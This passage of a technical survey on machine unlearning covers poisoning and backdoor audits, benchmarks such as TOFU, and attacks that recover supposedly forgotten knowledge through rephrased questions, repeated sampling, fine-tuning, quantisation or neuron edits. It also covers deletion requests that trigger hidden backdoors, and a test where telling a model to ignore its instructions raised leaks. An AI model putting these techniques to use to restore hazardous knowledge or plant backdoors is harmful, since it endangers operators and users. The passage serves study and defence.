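| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5% | 87.3% |

Fine-tuning, the best method against indiscriminate poison, had no effect here. Noisy fine-tuning did best and improved with more computation, from 2.0% after six passes to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. Retraining the last layers did not work better with more computation. Selective Synaptic Dampening left a large share of the trace at every setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried.

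The ranking changed again for the language model. With noise in 2.5% of the reviews, the auditor identified 14.3% of the noisy reviews at a false positive rate of 10%. Noisy fine-tuning lowered this to 11.0% and SCRUB to 13.0%, but accuracy fell to about 81–82%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. After four fifths of the budget for noisy fine-tuning, the auditor still identified 12.5% of the noisy reviews and accuracy was still 88.2%.

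No method fully removed the targeted poison or the backdoor. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier, but it also cut accuracy by much more than ten percentage points. The targeted attack is an awkward test because it failed on 71.2% of the 100 targeted test pictures even before unlearning.

These results are strong evidence that none of the eight methods is a general substitute for retraining. They are weaker evidence of a danger to individuals, because the auditor could confidently identify fewer than 3% of the noisy pictures even before unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that their indiscriminate attack was unrealistic, because they set no limit on how much the poisoned pictures could differ from real ones.

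### Why the poison might be hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poison moves the model further than ordinary data do, so an unlearning method with a small budget runs out of steps before it can undo the change. They tested this with logistic regression on the internal activations of a ResNet-18, where the best parameters are unique and a retrained model is easy to find. Removing 384 poisoned examples changed the parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones, for both indiscriminate and targeted poison.

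The second explanation is that poison moves the parameters at right angles to the directions in which clean examples push them, so training on clean data hardly undoes the damage. To test this, the researchers generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 features each, of which only the first 50 varied much, and fitted a linear regression. They compared 1,000 poisoned examples with 3,200 clean ones, a number chosen so that removing either group would move the parameters equally far. For the poisoned group, the gradients of the clean data were almost at right angles to the direction towards the retrained model.

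A likely reason is that the clean data hardly varied in the other 950 features, so it gave almost no information about their weights. Training on clean pictures leaves the white-square backdoor in place for a similar reason.

The second explanation cannot account for all the results. It applies to methods that train only on clean data, but gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use the poisoned examples and still fell short. Under this explanation, fine-tuning should also fail against indiscriminate poison, the kind used in the linear experiment, but on the real network fine-tuning did best against that kind. Both experiments used linear models, so they show that these mechanisms can occur, but not how much each contributed in the networks.

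### Success depends on the attack

The benchmark *MUBox* reports more favourable results for unlearning against a simple backdoor. It compares 23 methods, mostly on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In one test, 5,000 training pictures carried a small patch in the corner and the label of one target class. When given all the poisoned pictures, most methods reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept accuracy high.

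Which methods worked depended on the attack. In a second test, an attacker swapped labels between pairs of classes. FCS and NIU, two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, were among the best methods when 2,500 labels were wrong, but both left the patch backdoor partly working, with an attack success rate of about 35% after FCS. Sparse fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but in the label-swapping test the model still predicted many of the 2,500 wrong labels. With 5,000 wrong labels, however, sparse fine-tuning gave the best balance of accuracy and removal.

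These results probably differ from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues because the poisons differ. A patch with a fixed target label teaches the model one simple rule, and a method can weaken that rule without undoing everything else the model learned from the pictures. Witches' Brew and Gaussian noise have no such visible pattern. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a similar reason why Selective Synaptic Dampening failed in their tests after it had worked against patches in earlier ones.

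### Do planted examples behave like ordinary ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted examples are unusual, so they may be harder or easier to remove than the records people actually withdraw.

Planted examples are likely to be harder to unlearn than typical ones. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) estimates each example's privacy loss from the size of its gradients during training. This loss limits how far the model's distribution can differ from that of a model trained without the example. The paper proves that the number of noisy fine-tuning steps sufficient to unlearn an example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss. If the other terms in the formula are small, multiplying the loss by ten adds a fixed number of steps rather than multiplying them by ten. In experiments, the privacy loss also predicted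 how hard examples were to unlearn by ordinary fine-tuning. A marked frog labelled "ship" conflicts with the rest of the data and probably has large gradients, so fine-tuning may fail to remove its influence even if it succeeds for a typical frog.

*MUBox* shows that planted examples can also be easier to remove than ordinary ones. SCRUB removed the patch backdoor, but when it had to forget 1,000 random pictures, the model still classified all of them correctly, compared with 90.1% for the retrained model. A second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss, gave the same results on both tests. An operator who tested either method only with a patch would have concluded that it worked, although it had barely changed the model's behaviour on ordinary pictures. The difference in size between the forget sets seems unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

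Ordinary records also differ among themselves. *MUBox* includes tests on the 1,000 training pictures with the lowest loss and on 1,000 with the highest.

| Accuracy on the forgotten pictures | Lowest loss | Random | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained model | 93.1% | 90.1% | 67.3% |
| After SCRUB | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

The benchmark describes the low-loss pictures as the worst case and the high-loss ones as easier to unlearn, because accuracy on the high-loss pictures falls further after retraining. The order is reversed if difficulty is measured by distance from the retrained model. SCRUB missed the target by 6.9 points on the low-loss pictures and by 31.9 on the high-loss ones. This reversed order fits better with the results of Sepahvand and colleagues and the audits of strongly memorised pictures described earlier.

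Gaussian noise is probably a better stand-in for a private record than a backdoor is. Each picture keeps its true label and has its own noise, so the model has to learn many small, separate details instead of one shared rule. But the score measures only the noise's influence, and a method could remove that while leaving what the model learned from the rest of the picture, such as a face.

An operator can reduce the mismatch by choosing which pictures to plant. Noise can be added to any picture, so the planted set can include typical records, rare ones and several from the same person, in roughly the proportions likely in real requests. The operator should then compare scores within each group, because a good average could hide a trace in the rare records. As with membership attacks, the operator should also run the test on the original model and a retrained one. If the original model shows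 no trace of the noise in some group, that group needs a per-example audit instead.

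## Testing removal in language models

An operator testing an image classifier can usually list the forget set and train at least one model without it. Both are difficult with a large language model. The same fact can appear in many documents. In the earlier example, three web pages gave a woman's home address, and an operator who removed only one of them left the address in the model. A real operator would not know how many such pages exist, and some might give the address in another language or within a long article about something else.

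Putting the whole article in the forget set causes a different problem, because most of its content is harmless. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) tested models that had learned facts from longer passages of text. Unlearning removed the unwanted facts and the facts worth keeping at similar rates.

Retraining a large language model for a single removal request is far too expensive, so the operator has no retrained model to compare against. Researchers therefore study small artificial cases where they can afford to retrain.

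### A benchmark of invented authors

*TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the most common of these cases. It has profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, according to *KUDA* (2026). A tester fine-tunes a language model on all 200 authors, applies unlearning to a few of them and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. The model's original training data should not include these authors, and fine-tuning on 4,000 short answers takes little computation.

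The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses the smallest set because many real requests concern only a few people.

The benchmark's main score, forget quality, builds on a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, paraphrased

Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, so the formula uses a typical probability per token (a word or part of a word). If this probability is 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.8 for the right one, the truth ratio is 0.25. A model that was never trained on text about the author might assign 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1.

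Forget quality is the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). For every cut-off, the test compares the share of truth ratios below it in the two models, and keeps the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score near 1 therefore means the test found no sign of a difference. When *TOFU* compared retrained models with one another, they scored between 0.77 and 0.99 on the forget data.

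With two forgotten authors, the score depends on only 40 questions. If the largest difference is five questions out of 40, forget quality is 0.919. A difference of six gives about 0.77, and a difference of ten still gives 0.16, which most statisticians would not count as evidence of a difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score also depends significantly on whether the tester uses the paraphrased answer or the original wording. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained one on paraphrases but not on the sentences it was trained on.

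### Asking in a different way

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether people can still get supposedly forgotten answers out of models with high forget quality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on data about all the TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods.

Two of the methods add material to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Their forget quality was at most 0.006 when the forget set contained 20 authors. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the other four methods, using the forget set of two authors. The four methods were negative preference optimisation (NPO), the softened form of ascent described earlier; SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal signals for the forget set.

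A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical questions, multiple choice and text completion. It revised the attempts that failed. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Range over the eight styles |
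|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, yet attacks succeeded only 13 percentage points less often than without unlearning. Direct requests for a factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so elaborate questions were not necessary. Much of the mismatch may therefore arise because forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, while attack success depends on what the model writes.

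The attack success rates probably overstate how much information survived. Gupta and colleagues report no rate for a model that never trained on the two authors, so it is unclear how many successes were guesses. In one example, the model unlearned with SimNPO correctly output Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which someone could guess from his surname.

The judge also counted some wrong answers as leaks. Al-Kuwaiti's invented parents are a florist and a game developer. The model called them an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. When a human checked ten responses, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. But the wrong answer about the parents shares 11 of the correct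 answer's 14 words, in the same order, so word overlap is weak evidence that the model recovered a fact.

Other responses are very unlikely to be guesses. AltPO's model produced the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and NPO's model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. Some of the information meant to be deleted clearly survived, though the exact share is uncertain.

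Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any adversarial rewriting. Of 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because there is no comparison with the original model, which had learned about the authors in English. This test also used a different measure, which counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. A correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with an English reference.

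The study covers one small model, and its attacks involve only two invented authors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for larger models and for facts about real people, which are often repeated in many places.

Asking an ordinary question many times can bring back an answer that unlearning was meant to remove. Testers often have the model choose the most probable token at each step, which gives the same answer every time. In normal use, models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the removed answer appears in 2% of these randomly sampled responses, the probability of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *Leak@k*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that sensitive information reliably returned this way after almost all existing unlearning methods. Repeated sampling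 also gives a model more chances to guess the answer, so the retrained model should get the same number of tries for a fair comparison.

### Detecting which texts were unlearned

An attacker may be able to tell that a model has unlearned a text without recovering any of the text. Gupta and colleagues measured this with a membership-based score whose ideal value is zero. After models unlearned two authors, the score was 4.3 for SimNPO, but 29.4 for NPO and −29.9 for RMU. NPO's high forget quality therefore did not mean that its forgotten texts were hard to detect.

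*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024; ICML 2025) introduces U-LiRA+, a stricter audit for text that builds on U-LiRA, the likelihood-ratio audit described earlier. Under this audit, unlearned texts remained highly detectable. According to the paper, someone who can compare the model before and after unlearning may also be able to identify the deleted texts with confidence.

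Mou, in a Stanford student project, tested four unlearning methods on 258 language models and identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. This kind of audit looks for traces of the unlearning itself. If a model gives strange answers about one person, for instance, an observer may infer that someone asked the operator to remove that person's data.

### Stored or inferred?

An unlearned model may give an answer it was meant to forget because the information is still stored in its parameters, or because it can infer the answer from what it was meant to keep, as with Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. If the answer can be inferred, a retrained model should also be able to give it.

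Further training of an unlearned model can reveal information that questioning it does not. An attacker briefly fine-tunes the model on related text and checks whether the forgotten material returns. However, this training may teach the model the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some tests introduce substantial new information into the model, and that results vary considerably between tasks, so a recovery on one task may not carry over to another.

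Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning against an attacker who fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten. They then asked the model about other facts of the same kind that could not be worked out from the first group, so the fine-tuning had not taught it the answers. Accuracy returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the experiment in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

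This is a good control because, for example, learning the birthdays of 50 people does not reveal those of 50 others. If the model gives the second group's birthdays correctly after training on the first group's, it must already have stored them. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts learned in fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. Tests on TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors, may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is for facts from pretraining.

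Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, add the other important control, a model that never learned the material. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean text, and a second one, called the oracle, on the English text alone. To remove the first model's knowledge of Korean, they trained it to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

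The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for the same 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean. In both experiments, they tried several learning rates and compared the attacker's best results.

This experiment separates the two explanations better than any set of questions could. All three models received the same new information, so fresh learning cannot explain the difference. Inference from retained data cannot explain it either, because the oracle had trained on the same retained data. The first model must have kept something useful for Korean in its parameters, even though its outputs matched those of a model that had never trained on Korean.

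The result concerns broad skills, so it does not prove that a single private fact would survive in the same way. A model might relearn Korean quickly because it kept general features of the language while losing particular sentences. To test private facts, an auditor could fine-tune both an unlearned and a retrained model on one group of forgotten people, then test both on a second, unrelated group. If only the unlearned model answers correctly, it still stored the information.

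### How unlearning hides knowledge

Researchers can also recover answers without further training by examining the model's internal signals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that others had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

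The researchers tested the models on a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. 新智元 reports that some models scored close to 25%, the level of random guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

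Two mechanisms seem to explain the low scores. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts much like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the calculation. The other mechanism suppresses the answer shortly before the output. The report finds it in models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. These methods raised the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by a factor of several hundred for TAR.

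In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the model's internal signals raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the rest of the model must still have been able to produce them. However, without a model that never trained on the cybersecurity texts for comparison, it is unclear how many answers came from those texts and how many from general knowledge of computing.

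Changing neurons that respond to all kinds of text could also affect unrelated answers. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning can damage harmless knowledge in ways that standard benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer.

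### Reduced numerical precision

Unlearned material can also return by accident. Operators often store a language model's parameters with fewer digits (quantisation) so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, each parameter in a group can take only 16 values.

Suppose quantisation rounds parameters to values 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so quantisation undoes the change. If this happens to most of the parameters that unlearning changed, the quantised model will behave much like the model before unlearning. In experiments from 2024, rounding unlearned models to 4 bits brought back a substantial fraction of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

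Rounding adds no new facts, so the model cannot have recovered the information by learning it again. Methods that protect the model's other abilities by making very small changes are probably the most vulnerable. An operator who plans to release a compressed model should therefore test that version and, if a retrained model is available, compress it in the same way for comparison.

### Methods that resist recovery

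The new model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method. They then use distillation, training a new model from random parameters to imitate the resulting model. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs has no direct way to pass into the new parameters.

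After distillation, models relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic tests, the weakest results came from distilling a model unlearned with RMU, which still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the others. The best suppressed model got 1.3% of the unwanted problems right and 80% of the others.

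Training a new model takes about as much computation as retraining, though the operator doesn't have to label all the training data. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

α determines how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, each parameter shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the skills to be kept, or until it has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn but requires more training to repair the model.

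At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Other methods designed to resist relearning, which do not damage and repair the model in this way, lost much of their protection when the attacker trained for longer.

UNDO worked less well at removing dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. It still made this knowledge harder to relearn, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

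Distillation also doesn't guarantee the removal of private records. The suppressed model's answers to related texts may still carry information about a deleted person, just as mislabelled pictures affected SELENA's student model through near-copies. The operator would also have to keep that person's documents out of the texts used for distillation.

Training a model to withhold information can be enough to resist simple attacks. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate another that has been instructed not to answer questions about Harry Potter. When the researchers told the instructed model to ignore its instructions, its score for revealing answers rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40. The trained model's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Its refusals did not depend on an instruction that a user could cancel, but this does not show that the facts were gone.

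Other methods prepare for removal during the original training. Selective gradient masking, described by Anthropic (2025), confines what the model learns from dangerous material to a set of parameters that the operator can later delete. Restoring the deleted knowledge reportedly took seven times as much retraining as it did after ordinary unlearning. GRAM, a related Anthropic method, adds a separate group of neurons for each category of risky knowledge. Its results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in production models. Both methods require the operator to choose the categories before training, which is possible for a subject such as cybersecurity but not for a person who asks for deletion years later.

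## New risks created by deletion requests

Someone with access to a model before and after a deletion can compare the two versions, and the difference may reveal the record that a person wanted removed. Dishonest users can also use deletion requests to change a model's behaviour or waste the operator's computing time.

### Comparing the old and new models

In the first section's table of eight pictures, any loss threshold that flagged a member also flagged the horse, a non-member with a loss of 0.01. If the operator deletes the frog and retrains, the frog's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.15, while the horse's stays near 0.01 because neither model trained on it. An attacker who recorded both losses before the deletion can then tell the two pictures apart.

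Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first demonstrated such an attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. Their attacker feeds the class probabilities that both versions of the model give for a record into a classifier, which has learned from shadow models how a deletion changes those probabilities. In the main tests, the operator removed one record from a training set of 5,000 and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives the AUC of an ordinary membership attack on the old model and of the comparison attack, where 0.5 means guessing.

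| Data and model | Training and test accuracy | Ordinary attack | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, decision tree | 85.3%, 83.4% | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Traffic accidents, decision tree | 72.2%, 70.1% | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Instagram check-ins, logistic regression | 50.8%, 43.9% | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Handwritten digits, small network | 95.4%, 95.1% | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet network | 94.2%, 47.7% | 0.630 | 0.881 |

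Deletion did the most additional harm to privacy in models that generalise well, such as the decision trees. An ordinary membership inference attack reveals almost nothing about these models' training data because they respond similarly to members and non-members. Comparing the model before and after deletion cancels whatever the two versions have in common, such as how easy a record is to classify, so even a small change stands out. Removing one record from a decision tree's training data can change the questions the tree uses to sort records.

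However, models that generalise well do not always leak. The comparison attack barely beat guessing on the digits network and did no better on small networks trained on the census and accident data. A likely reason is that retraining a network involves new random choices, which shift its outputs for every record and hide the effect of one deletion.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that operators usually discard the old model, so its attacks try to infer the label of a deleted class from the new model alone. But an attacker doesn't need the operator's copy of the old model. The attack by Chen and colleagues can use saved answers from the old model, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep the earlier version.

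### Reconstructing the deleted record

Comparing the models from before and after a deletion can also reveal what the deleted record contained. In the earlier one-parameter model, deleting the 9 from the training data 2, 4 and 9 changed the average from 5 to 3. Anyone who sees both averages and knows that there were originally three numbers can calculate the deleted one as 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends this to models with many parameters. The attacker reverses the Newton step described earlier, multiplying the observed change in the parameters by the curvature to recover the deleted example's gradient. For linear regression, the gradient is the record's features multiplied by one unknown number. These models normally include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record, so the gradient's entry for that feature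 is the unknown number. If the recovered gradient is 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3, and the last entry belongs to the constant feature, dividing by 0.3 gives a record of 2, 5 and 1. The attacker has no training data, but can estimate the curvature from public records of the same kind.

For models that predicted income from American survey data, the reconstructions were almost perfect. A likelihood-ratio attack on a single such model had done little better than guessing. The method also recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures from simple classifiers, but these classifiers labelled only 40% to 50% of new pictures correctly. The attacker had both sets of parameters, and only one record changed at a time, so a deep network may leak much less when records are deleted in groups.

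Language models can leak deleted text in a similar way. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on three datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the texts. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted text and generates the rest, favouring tokens whose probability fell after the deletion. At one setting, each token's score is its old probability squared, divided by its new probability. A token that fell from 20% to 5% scores 0.8, while one that stayed at 40% scores 0.4. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the second half in full.

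| Dataset and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The old model already leaked some of the texts, and the deletion made the leak worse. The additional leak was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and memorised more. The new model alone revealed almost nothing, so the deletion did protect people from an attacker who had never seen the old model.

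### Why exact retraining does not prevent the leak

All these attacks work against retraining from scratch, because exact unlearning guarantees nothing about what someone can learn from having both the original and the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) notes that privacy depends on what the outputs reveal, which perfect retraining does not constrain.

A more accurate deletion can help the attacker. If a less accurate update had moved the average to 3.2 instead of 3, the attacker would have calculated 8.6 instead of 9. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes a related conflict in verification, where a difference large enough to prove a deletion is also large enough to reveal membership. It proposes building the deletion into the parameters and then masking the change from outside queries.

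People who did not ask for a deletion can lose privacy too. Fu and colleagues found that comparing both models also helped an attacker identify retained records. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A service publishes the median age of five people aged 30, 34, 41, 50 and 62, which is 41. The oldest person then asks for deletion. The service now publishes the lower of the two middle ages among the remaining four, 34, which reveals someone else's age.

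Cohen and colleagues also prove that a much larger leak is possible. They construct a task that an operator can perform once with differential privacy. But if the operator retrains after every deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one by one. A definition of unlearning based only on retraining therefore cannot rule out such a leak. Because the task is artificial, the proof does not show that ordinary classifiers leak this much.

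### Reducing the leak

An operator who provides a model as a service can limit what the model's answers reveal. Chen and colleagues tested several defences on logistic regression with the check-in data.

| Defence | AUC of the comparison attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Show only the highest probability | 0.947 |
| Make all probabilities less extreme (temperature scaling) | 0.635 |
| Show only the predicted label | 0.546 |
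| Differentially private training, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 |

Showing only the label hides the model's confidence, which users may need to decide when to trust the model. The protection may also be weaker than the table suggests, because the survey by Liu and colleagues describes a later attack that needs only labels. The attacker alters the input slightly and observes when each version of the model changes its answer.

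These output limits don't help if the parameters are public. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) found that adding noise to the new parameters, removing some of them or training further could prevent reconstruction, but made the model much less useful. According to *UnlearnShield* (2026), noise defences borrowed from other settings work poorly because they mainly change the gradient's size, while the attacker relies on its direction.

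Grouping deletions makes it harder to separate one record's effect from another's. If the operator deletes both the 4 and the 9 from the one-parameter model, the attacker can calculate only their sum, 13. Deleting ten check-in records together instead of one gave only partial protection, lowering the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. Waiting to group requests also conflicts with the GDPR's requirement to erase data "without undue delay".

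Differential privacy gives the only proven limit on the leak, but the noise it adds usually lowers accuracy. The guarantee must also cover every version of the model the operator releases. If each version separately satisfies ε = 1, the standard guarantee weakens to ε = 11 against someone who sees the original and ten updates.

### Deletions that release hidden poison

A dishonest contributor can plant two groups of training examples, one that causes harmful behaviour and another that masks it. Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly when the picture's score is positive. Clean data contribute +3, the harmful examples −5 and the masking examples +5, so the total is +3 and the model looks normal. If the contributor then asks for the masking examples to be deleted, the total falls to −2 and the classifier mislabels the picture.

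Di, Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this attack on image classifiers in *Hidden Poison* (2023). It worked when the operator retrained from scratch, because retraining removes the masking examples and keeps the harmful ones. The attacker can also choose when to activate the attack. Di and colleagues imagine someone timing a failure in a social network's image filter to embarrass a politician just before an election.

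In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to hide a backdoor. All the planted pictures keep their correct labels, and the attacker asks to delete only pictures they supplied themselves. A person checking the labels or the origin of the request would therefore find nothing wrong. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after 250 pictures were deleted.

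| Unlearning method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining (SISA) | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |
| PUMA (reweighting the retained data) | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% → 80.8% |

The result for sharded retraining is surprising. The deletion left about 1,250 of the 1,500 masking pictures in the training data, yet a model trained from the start with only 1,000 masking pictures had an attack success rate of 21.8%. The choice of which 250 pictures to delete may matter, but the size of the jump needs independent confirmation.

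A search for backdoors before release is likely to miss this backdoor because the trigger hardly works yet. The operator therefore has to repeat the search after every deletion. Repairing the model at that point can reduce its accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues tried removing neurons that clean pictures seldom activate, the backdoor survived until accuracy had fallen substantially.

Liu and colleagues also list defences that reject a deletion request if it changes the model suspiciously, or that ignore unusual records in the request. Either could deny an honest person their legal right to deletion. A safer response is to carry out the deletion but delay releasing the new model while examining the same contributor's remaining data, since that is where the harmful examples are. An attacker who uses several accounts could still evade this check.

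### Requests for altered or carefully chosen records

Some attacks need no preparation during training. In *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an attacker asked the model's operator to unlearn pictures that looked like training pictures but contained small, deliberate changes, and the operator did so using gradient ascent. With 10 to 100 of these pictures and full access to the model, the attacker lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures by about 80 percentage points on average.

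Comparing each submitted image with stored fingerprints or with the originals did not reliably stop the attack. An honest person may submit a compressed copy, so the check has to allow small differences. The harmful copies were often closer to the originals than the compressed ones.

It is safer for the operator to use the submitted picture only to find the stored original, and then unlearn the original. This requires keeping the training data, and an attacker can still choose which genuine records to withdraw. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of ten genuine pictures. After gradient ascent, the worst set left an error of 30.9% on the retained pictures, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes another attack that uses genuine training data and passes an exact fingerprint check. The operator therefore also has to test the new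 model's accuracy before releasing it.

### Requests that force retraining

The Newton-based certified method described earlier requires retraining whenever its error budget runs out. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) shows that an attacker can contribute slightly altered records that use up this budget quickly when the operator deletes them.

On pictures of handwritten 3s and 8s, the attack cut the average number of fast deletions between retrainings from 132 to about 8. If retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a fast deletion, the average request then takes about 13 times as much computation as it did before the attack. Across four datasets, the number of fast deletions fell by 67% to 94%. The initial model's accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The attack also worked about as well when the attacker had only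 similar data instead of the real training set.

A stronger penalty on large parameters makes the model less sensitive to each record. In one test, this allowed 512 fast deletions between retrainings even under attack, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. Rejecting highly influential records before training would remove some legitimate records too. Marchant and colleagues note that exact deletion formulas, such as those for linear regression, are immune to the attack because deleting any record takes the same time. For other models, an operator can limit the computation by collecting requests and retraining on a schedule, but people then wait longer for deletion.

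### Handling a deletion request

1. Confirm the requester's identity and match the request to stored training records. Use the stored originals, never the submitted copies.
2. Review the contributor's other records, and look for unusual patterns across related accounts.
3. Group the request with others if the legal deadline allows it.
4. Carry out the deletion with a method that suits the promise made to the person, and set aside enough computing time for a full retraining.
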